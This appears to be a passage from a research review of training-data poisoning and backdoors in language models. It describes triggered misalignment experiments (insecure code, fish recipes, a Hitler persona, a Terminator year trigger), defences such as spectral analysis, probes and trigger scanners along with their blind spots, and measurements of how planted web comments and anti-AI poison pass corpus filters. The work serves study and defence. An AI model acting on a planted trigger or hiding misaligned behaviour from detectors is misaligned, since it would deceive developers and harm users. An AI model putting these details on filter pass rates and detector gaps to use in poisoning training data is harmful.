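Some of the misalignment that seems suppressed may only be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats in various proportions. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as code. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22% of the answers were misaligned, and some misalignment appeared with as little as 5%.

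A second experiment used recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave some when the questions had a maritime setting, including in 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. These questions had nothing to do with cooking, so the model had learned to associate a general tendency toward misaligned answers with the sea.

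Nobody planted a trigger in either data set, but both models behaved as if they had a backdoor. The linear model explains this the same way it explains the effect of clean examples on ordinary backdoors. Benign chats confine the correction to the features that distinguish the bad examples, such as code or fish.

Training on benign chats afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such chats, only 0.41% of answers in the code format were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate without the format. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

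A small number of examples can implant a backdoor. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, with individually harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. These questions asked for an unusual answer format, while the 3,000 ordinary examples in the training data did not. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and asked for that format, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies to a question about its name, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

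The format is an ordinary trigger, but the training data contains none of the misaligned answers. The model had to infer from the biographical details who was supposed to be speaking. In an inductive backdoor, the model also infers the trigger. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. In the first film, set in 1984, the robot is a killer. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals.

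### Meanings as shared features

In most of these cases, the corrupted examples share a feature and a consistent response, if a feature can be a topic, a setting or an implied character. The idea also explains why benign data tend to confine a behaviour instead of erasing it. But defining features this broadly makes the idea much harder to apply, because one set of examples can share many such features, and the data alone don't determine which a model will learn.

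Drake and Eberstadt trained a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model on the insecure code. When they trained only a small adapter, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same examples. Their explanation is that an adapter can make only a few kinds of change, so a general shift towards a malicious character is an easy way to fit all the examples at once. Training all the weights lets the model learn the insecure code itself.

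They also found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to this character. Adding it to another model that shared only its pretraining with the first raised misalignment to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. So a shared meaning can be a real feature inside the network even when no word or phrase in the data corresponds to it.

This explanation is still incomplete. Full training on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment in about 24% of answers. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose to about 50%. The increase occurred with three different random seeds. If the misalignment came only from the shared character, blocking that character during training should have reduced it.

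Models also don't always learn the meaning that a person would see. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the 90-example experiment with an added instruction that made the odd answers seem acceptable, hoping that the model would not adopt the character in general. The resulting models rarely claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so in nearly all replies with it. Some models also made the claim after an instruction with the opposite meaning, or one that shared only a few words with the original, so the learned condition evidently depended partly on wording.

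The response can also differ in form from the training data. Models trained on insecure code can praise Nazis, though the code examples contain no such praise. Hu and colleagues planted declarations that stated a rule, and the finished agents then acted on it. In *Winter Soldier*, neither the trigger nor the response is in the data, so a rule about what the examples visibly share fails completely.

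Under a broader rule that does cover that case, corrupted examples implant a behaviour when their effects on the weights add up for the inputs where the behaviour appears. In a linear model, this is the same as sharing a feature, but in a neural network, text with no obvious resemblance can move the weights in similar directions. The broader rule is also less practical, because checking whether a set of documents satisfies it requires a trained model and some idea of which behaviour to look for.

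## Attempts to tell harmful memorization from harmless

Defenders rarely know which behaviour an attacker has planted, so most tests for poisoning look for side effects of a backdoor in the training data or the trained model.

### Filtering and robust learning

Someone who must train on suspect data can try to filter it, deleting enough poisoned examples to make the rest safe to learn from. Alternatively, they can train on everything with a method that produces a classifier no trigger can fool. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, these two tasks are nearly equivalent. Their measure of safety is the robust loss of a classifier h:

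robust loss = share of examples (x, y) for which h(T(x)) ≠ y for at least one permitted trigger T

A spam classifier has a low robust loss if it still sorts mail correctly after a sender adds any permitted mark. Suppose poison makes up at most a third of the training data. If filtering keeps nearly all the clean examples, and some classifier has a low robust loss on what remains, then the defender can learn a classifier that is also robust on new inputs. Conversely, a defender with a robust learning method can filter the data this way if poison makes up at most a sixth of it and the method can tolerate twice that share. Roughly, a robust classifier ignores the mark and so disagrees with the false labels, which lets the defender find the examples to delete.

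The proof assumes that the defender knows which triggers are permitted, that none of them changes an input's true class, and that there are enough clean examples to learn from. The equivalence is in how much data the tasks need, and it extends to computing time only if the robust loss can be minimized efficiently.

Under the same assumptions, adversarial training can reveal that a data set contains poison. It trains the classifier to label spam as spam whatever mark it carries. A classifier that does this cannot fit marked spam labeled "not spam", so its robust loss on the training data stays high. In a test on handwritten digits, this loss rose with the share of poisoned images. When there is too little poison to raise the loss noticeably, the theory guarantees that the resulting classifier is still robust.

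The permitted triggers for images might be all alterations below a certain size, but for a language model they would have to include every phrase, date, topic or style that should not affect the answer. Nobody can list all of these, let alone test each one on every document.

### Natural features that work as triggers

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every defence needs assumptions about the attack or the clean data. They pasted pictures of hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph from another class could then make the trained network classify it as a cat, even though every altered training image was a fairly plausible picture of a cat with the correct label.

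Some triggers exist without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet data label it "tennis ball". A learning algorithm treats both the tennis ball and a planted mark as features that go with a label. Text has many similar cases. For example, the opening words of a common software licence reliably predict the rest. A model that continues them correctly has learned a fixed response to a particular phrase, but people wouldn't normally call that a backdoor.

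Khaddaj and colleagues describe the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Others assume that the trigger is small, so they do not cover triggers such as hats. Another approach assumes that learning the poison does not improve accuracy on clean data, an assumption that can fail when poisoned examples have correct labels.

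Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the result. They work only if the features that matter for accuracy appear in more examples than an attacker can poison. If Feldman is right that rare cases matter for accuracy, real data do not meet this condition. In practice, these defences can protect against only a few poisoned examples without a large loss of accuracy.

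### Examples that a model fits early or late

In the linear model, gradient descent learns a correction shared by many examples faster than an isolated error. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in image networks. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR10 with each of nine attacks, the loss always fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Networks tend to fit random label errors late, so training speed looks like a promising way to separate harmful corruption from harmless.

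Deleting the examples with the lowest loss did not work. Some poisoned images still had a high loss, and certain attacks needed only 50 or 100 images to succeed, so the few that deletion missed could be enough. Later in training, many clean images also had a low loss.

Li and colleagues therefore widened the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images during the first 20 of 100 passes. Whenever the loss on an image fell below 0.5, their algorithm pushed it back up. Clean images stayed near this threshold, while poisoned ones, which the network learned fastest, tended to fall below it. The algorithm then set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and, for the remaining passes, trained the network to get these wrong and the others right.

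Across ten attacks on CIFAR10, this method cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. Accuracy on clean images was 85%, slightly higher than without the defence but below the 89% that a network trained on clean data reached. The method did worse against some triggers that blend into the background, probably because clean images contain similar patterns.

The shared trigger and the consistent response both contribute to this difference in speed. But the method is designed for far more poison than web-scale data would contain. If one document in a million is poisoned, even in the best case 9,999 of every 10,000 documents in the lowest-loss 1% are clean. For a language model, many of these clean documents would probably be boilerplate and other duplicated text. Li and colleagues worked only with images.

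An older defence that Manoj and Blum describe, iterative trimmed loss minimization, makes the opposite assumption, that corrupted examples should have a higher loss. It therefore trains repeatedly on the examples with the lowest loss. This suits random label errors and has also worked against some backdoors.

The amount of poison may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster at higher poisoning rates. In the worked calculation, the model learns 100 triggered examples five times as fast as an isolated error, but learns five triggered examples only 1.2 times as fast. A defender who doesn't know how much poison there is may not know whether to delete the examples with the lowest loss or those with the highest.

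Loss curvature is a more dependable way to find isolated errors. Garg and colleagues ranked training images by how sharply the loss curved around them. A randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one at least 99.9% of the time for handwritten digits, 93–97% for CIFAR10 and 84–91% for CIFAR100. Their method needs only one trained network, whereas memorization scores require thousands.

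Curvature did not flag duplicate images with the same label, which the network probably did not have to memorize individually. Each poisoned example with a common trigger also helps the network learn the others, so a search for high curvature would probably find mostly the least harmful errors.

### Traces of a shared trigger

Spectral analysis looks directly for a feature that many examples share. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects its internal representation h of every example with a given label. The next step is to find the direction v along which these representations vary most. Each example j then gets the score

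score(j) = |(h_j − average h) · v|

and the defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, a network that has learned the trigger represents poisoned examples more like one another than like clean examples with the same label, which creates a dominant direction of variation. The test therefore depends on a shared trigger and a common label.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), as few as 250 poisoned images in CIFAR10 produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The paper's test for poisoned images often found all of them. Networks retrained without those images had an error rate on triggered images within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

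Later results were more mixed. Li and colleagues found that the test worked well against two kinds of attack but poorly against four others whose triggers cover the whole image. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the separation between clean and poisoned examples can be weak at low poisoning rates, and that attackers can suppress it.

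A short calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the trigger moves their representations by a distance Δ, in a direction along which clean ones hardly vary. The variance in this direction is then

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The trigger stands out only if the variance it adds exceeds the largest variance in the clean data. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the distance Δ between the poisoned and clean means must be at least 4.6 times the standard deviation of the clean data in the direction where they vary most. If one in a million is poisoned, Δ must be 1,000 times that standard deviation. But experiments suggest that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Adding clean text could therefore hide the poison from this test without weakening the backdoor.

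Researchers have adapted the approach to language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data gave attack success rates of 100%. The procedure still sorts examples by label, and pretraining text has no such labels. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model, without using the training data. This can reveal what fine-tuning added, but not a backdoor planted during pretraining, which would be in both models.

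### Examples that reinforce one another

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For any feature, let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the given label on examples with that feature after training on k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because a model rarely gives the attacker's response before training on poisoned data and nearly always gives it afterwards. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

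To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR10 and used the results to estimate how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared in these groups most often.

After the new method removed suspected poison from the training data in eight attacks, networks trained on the rest classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly, almost the same share as for clean images. When spectral analysis was used to filter the data instead, the figure ranged from 13% to 86%. Another defence, which assumes that training on poisoned data doesn't improve performance on clean data, did at least as well as the new method in six of the eight cases.

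The new test initially failed on one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the poisoned images were enough to implant a complete backdoor, so adding another made no difference. The test worked once the researchers trained the networks on 30% of the data instead. Similarly, in the worked calculation, the hundredth triggered example adds only 0.0016D to the shift in new predictions, far less than the first.

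Training 100,000 large language models to check a data set is impractical, so researchers are looking for ways to trace behaviour back to training data that need less compute. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied language models that pick up a trait by training on another model's answers. A language model judge can find the responsible documents when the trait is obvious in the text, but a trait can carry over even after those documents are removed.

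Rosser and colleagues report that their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without a description of what to look for. The method doesn't need a trigger, so it could help with untriggered structured corruption, which most backdoor tests miss. However, a developer who knows the trait would still need to work out which documents to delete.

### Deliberately confusing labels

Qi and colleagues use harmless label noise to find poisoned examples. They give random labels to a small set of trusted images, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR10, and train a network on these images together with the suspect data, giving the random labels much more weight. This disrupts the link between ordinary image content and the correct labels, but the link between the trigger and the attacker's label survives because the trusted images don't contain the trigger. The network can no longer fit most clean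 examples but still fits most poisoned ones, so the defender removes the examples it still fits.

This method gives the defender more control than spectral analysis because it creates a difference between clean and poisoned examples instead of relying on one to emerge. In tests on image and malware classifiers, it outperformed 14 other defences across 14 kinds of attack.

The method detects a shared trigger that is absent from the trusted examples and consistently produces the same response. Random label errors have no such trigger, so the network should fit them poorly too, and they would probably escape detection. A false claim about a familiar topic would probably also escape, because the method's random labels would disrupt what the network has learned about the whole topic. It is also unclear how to apply the method to pretraining, where the confusing text would have to erase most of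 what a model has learned about language but preserve its response to an unknown phrase.

### Probes and steering

A user who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether the sleeper agents it had built reveal themselves in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method, which uses a linear probe. The probe is a direction u in the activations of one layer, and each input x gets the score

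score(x) = h(x) · u

where h(x) is the list of activations. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe worked even though the examples that determined its direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

The probe therefore relies on a difference inside the model between inputs that lead to the planted response and inputs that do not, so it does not have to recognize a particular phrase. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand, because there is nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. It would probably also miss a preference or false belief that is always active, because no input switches it on.

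If a direction indicates that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way, which is called steering, might turn the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions that Anthropic had used for its probe worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss the damage that steering did to the models' written answers.

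The probe may still be good at detection despite this failure. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for detecting and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) finds a similar split in backdoored models that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch.

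Most of these test models got their backdoors from fine-tuning, which may make detection unusually easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that its activations on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject. A backdoor learned from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining corpus may leave much fainter traces.

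### Recovering a trigger from memorized text

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft used memorization to find a backdoor's trigger. They observed that backdoored models readily reproduce the examples that implanted the backdoor. They gave each model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. In 12 models with the same backdoor, the training examples that the output most often resembled all contained the trigger.

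This is compatible with the near-zero memorization scores of poisoned examples. A model can reproduce the text of an example that it would have fitted even without training on it, and is more likely to do so when the training data contains many similar examples.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from a model and extracts fragments that recur in them. It then places short pieces of these fragments before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger:

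- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, which suggests that the model processes the fragment separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted response.

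The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger. It missed the other five because it either did not isolate the trigger in the text or did not rank the trigger among the top ten candidates. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

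The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest models tested, a single token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. A backdoor with a more precise trigger would be harder to find. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Llama model rarely responded to similar phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to be this precise.

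The method combines three clues: memorized text, a shared trigger and a consistent response. It works best when all three are strong. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works less well when the planted response varies. It is unlikely to flag random memorized errors, since they do not change the answers to unrelated prompts. However, it would miss planted preferences and false facts that have no separate trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed it for backdoors from fine-tuning, so its performance on pretraining poison is uncertain.

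Triggers that consist of a topic or an attitude are another weak point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor for prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger without fixed wording may rarely appear in a model's output, though it was not a full test of the scanner, which uses many more sampling settings.

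The same study proposes training a second model to match the suspect model's activations, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. When ranked by this difference, the one relevant text came second out of 512. The first and third were strings of numbers or arithmetic, so someone would still have had to recognize which text was relevant.

Even knowing the planted response may not be enough to find this kind of trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched inside models for the situation that triggers a known response. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

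The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* covers several types of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Such a warning may be enough for a company to reject a downloaded model, but it is much less useful to a developer who has spent months pretraining a model and needs to know which documents to remove.

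## Observations of web corpora and their filters

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made the poison themselves and put it directly into the training data. Text from the web gets there only after a crawler fetches the page, software extracts the text, and filters discard most of what arrives. Many language-model corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects roughly two billion pages a month.

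Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through reconstructions of three published filtering pipelines. The pipeline for the FineWeb corpus kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's kept 15.3%, and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%. Only 28.1% of the pages were in English, which explains much of the loss.

### Errors that nobody planted

Much of the corruption on the web is accidental. Software that reads a page with the wrong character encoding turns its text into odd symbols. Menus, cookie notices and licence texts repeat across huge numbers of pages. Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a browser to study their advertisements and found that about a third of the ad slots with readable text held stray program code, while the rest held automatic link suggestions.

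Spam in web text can leave traces in a model's vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together, so a long phrase gets its own token only if it was common in the text they used. According to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), more than 40% of the long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several related OpenAI models refer to pornography or online gambling. The study estimates that pages related to one such phrase made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. That estimate is uncertain, partly because a company may build its vocabulary from different text than it uses for training.

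### A nonsense phrase that models learned

The best-documented accidental error is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The digitization process read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

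Snoswell and colleagues prompted several language models to continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

The prompts came from the papers that contain the error, so the test shows only that the models had memorized the phrase in that setting, not that they would use it whenever they wrote about microscopes.

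The phrase did some harm, though it is unclear how much of that harm came from language models. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers. One journal retracted a paper that used it, and the publisher Elsevier corrected another after first defending the term. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that investigators treat the phrase as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated research papers. Paper mills could have copied it from one another, and the two Iranian papers came out before GPT-3 existed. Models may have helped it spread in the 2020s, but nobody has shown that a model wrote it into any particular paper.

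### The first demonstration that outsiders could alter datasets

Outsiders can also corrupt training data on purpose. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated this for widely used datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belonged to expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could have supplied different images to later users. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a malicious edit to Wikipedia could enter a permanent snapshot before volunteers reversed it.

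A local simulation, which left public datasets unchanged, replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The resulting model mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time.

Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted checks that show whether a file has changed, but three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked them. Expired domains are a smaller problem for language models because Common Crawl stores the text of each page, and a domain's new owner can't change that copy. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, so they studied how text could enter from ordinary websites instead.

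### Comments and advertisements

Comment sections let people add text to web pages they don't own. To estimate how often such text would reach a training corpus, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comment sections. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the Dolma 3 pipeline.

| Stage | Share that passes |
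|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the inserted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes heuristic filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the content of the comment made little difference. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. This makes sense because the filters evaluate whole documents, and a comment of about 38 words is usually a small part of one.

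The insertions were simulated, so no moderator or spam filter could delete them. The 3.4% also includes sites that require an account. In a separate count of pages with comments, only about 23% accepted them without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall figure would drop to about 0.03%. However, attackers can register accounts and choose pages that are likely to pass. The estimate also covers only one pipeline.

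Graf and colleagues apply their 0.13% estimate to the finding that 250 documents implanted a gibberish backdoor. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into a corpus. Hundreds of planted comments could therefore plausibly reach a corpus, but the calculation doesn't show that they would implant a backdoor, because the 250 documents were much longer than the comments and consisted partly of gibberish.

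Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found that none of the readable text in them came from an advertiser. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. Even when the researchers used a browser, most advertisements loaded in separate frames outside the page's own text.

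### Filters judge form more than content

Some opponents of AI have built tools that feed junk to the crawlers that collect training data. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages and mainly waste its time. Poison Fountain, a service that Futurism described in January 2026, is meant to damage the models by supplying text and code that look normal but contain mistakes.

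Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found at least one invented fact, misused function or logical error in 68% of them. They then tested how much of each tool's output the filters would keep.

| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
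| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The filters removed most of the tarpit text and much of the Poison Fountain text, but they removed the latter mainly because it is laid out like technical documentation. The FineWeb pipeline removed an even larger share of genuine documentation. The DCLM pipeline rejected nearly everything, including almost all the pages that FineWeb had accepted, so its low acceptance rates don't show that it can recognize errors. When Zhang and colleagues used DCLM's quality classifier alone, it accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

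Layout also affected whether tarpit pages passed filtering. The FineWeb pipeline kept 69.1% of pages from one blogger's home-made tarpit, although their text was meaningless. In a reconstruction of that tarpit, changing one formatting feature reduced the share of pages kept from 91.9% to 16.4%.

Code filters were even less selective. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code had mistakes, and filtering left that share roughly unchanged. This test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's training data came from.

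The filters also barely distinguish poison that is known to work from clean data. Zhang and colleagues compared the poisoned data from three published attacks with clean versions of the same examples, and the rates at which the filters kept the two differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

### What rewriting removes

Besides filtering web pages, some developers have a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects poison that has passed the filters. They planted four kinds of poison, each in at least 250 documents, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

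After rewriting, gibberish following a trigger survived in 1.2% of the documents, and text repeating the user's question after a trigger survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers to dangerous questions survived in 70%, but their triggers survived in only 6.7%, so rewriting usually separated the answer from its trigger.

Rewriting therefore works well against a backdoor that depends on a strange string but poorly against consistent falsehoods, probably because the falsehoods look more natural to the rewriting model. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used, might survive rewriting as often as a false claim does, but Graf and colleagues did not test this.

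### Deliberate pollution on the web

Junk from the anti-AI tools has reached real corpora, but only in small amounts. Zhang and colleagues looked up eight sites that Reddit users had identified as sources of it. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them, including 495 from a Nepenthes maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. It also stored 4,353 generated documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer.

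They then searched the FineWeb data from two earlier crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Their filtering test predicts about one, since Common Crawl had archived 36 pages from the maze in those crawls and the FineWeb pipeline keeps about 3% of such pages. The amount of junk may be larger, because the search covered only sites that people had disclosed.

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material. Tarpit text is close to random noise, and a handful of pages should have no measurable effect on a large model. Poison Fountain's mistakes are more plausible, but they would have to be consistent with one another to teach a model a particular wrong response, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the mistakes are consistent.

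The anti-AI campaigns of 2026 have had a more visible effect on AI search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group gained 46,000 followers between January and August. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search falsely reported that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to a coordinated Reddit campaign and partly to the AI's poor handling of its sources.

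AI search reads web pages when someone asks a question, so a false answer doesn't show that a model learned the falsehood in training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of reporters by skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that is far too soon for a company to have pretrained a new model on the journalist's page. Removing the page from search results would probably have stopped the error.

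Evidence that web text changes what models learn is much stronger for state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from six studies that government control of the media already affects the output of language models through their training data. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated media in open corpora, ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models. They also compared countries, but that evidence is correlational. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete memorized phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study did.

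The effect may be largest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Clean text on a political topic may then be too scarce to outweigh the official account, even if the government published that account without AI in mind.

Some propagandists are probably trying to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that DFRLab believes were almost certainly designed for this purpose. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data for this reason.

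DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published. When given the first sentence of an older article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine from the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The test shows that the model memorized the article, but not that it would repeat the claim when someone asked about it.

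The same test failed on articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived text isn't always used for training. But models seldom reproduce text that appears only a few times in their training data, so the pages may have been included anyway.

### No known backdoor from web text

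None of these cases is a backdoor. No published investigation appears to have traced a triggered behaviour in a deployed model to text that an outsider put on the web. The Gaperon models learned backdoors in pretraining, but their developers planted them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, an August 2026 overview, gives no example of a model that the movement has changed through training.

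Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison image datasets. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in one dataset, where the new owner was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. About 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed between its release and 2022, but the researchers saw nothing malicious in the sample they checked. Their search covered one method of attack on two datasets.

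How much the lack of a known case shows depends on how likely anyone would have been to find one. Suppose the probability that a model has a backdoor from web text is p, and that existing checks would reveal such a backdoor with probability d. If they reveal nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

If p is 10% and d is 90%, the probability falls to about 1%. If d is only 5%, it stays at about 9.5%.

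For a well-hidden backdoor, d is probably low. Existing tests can easily miss it, and companies rarely publish their training data for outsiders to search. A company that found a backdoor in its own model might also keep it private.

The lack of a known case is better evidence against conspicuous attacks than against subtle ones. If a common phrase made a popular chatbot produce gibberish, users would soon notice. A protest group that implanted a backdoor would have a reason to publish the trigger, and anyone could then test it. But most of these campaigns began in 2025 or 2026, and pages that Common Crawl archived in the first half of 2026 can have reached only the newest models, if any.

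## What the evidence implies for curating pretraining data

Developers curate web text mainly to improve a model's average performance. Their filters remove gibberish, repetition and malformed pages, the kinds of corruption that models tolerate best. Fluent text that teaches a trigger or a false claim can do more lasting harm, but filters keep it about as often as they keep clean text.

Fine-tuning data has the same problem, although developers can check it more closely. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones from a maths data set. One of the filters was a language model that judged each example's quality. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples. The best scored 0.378 on F1 (a perfect score is 1) and missed most of them, because they read like ordinary answers on the same subject.

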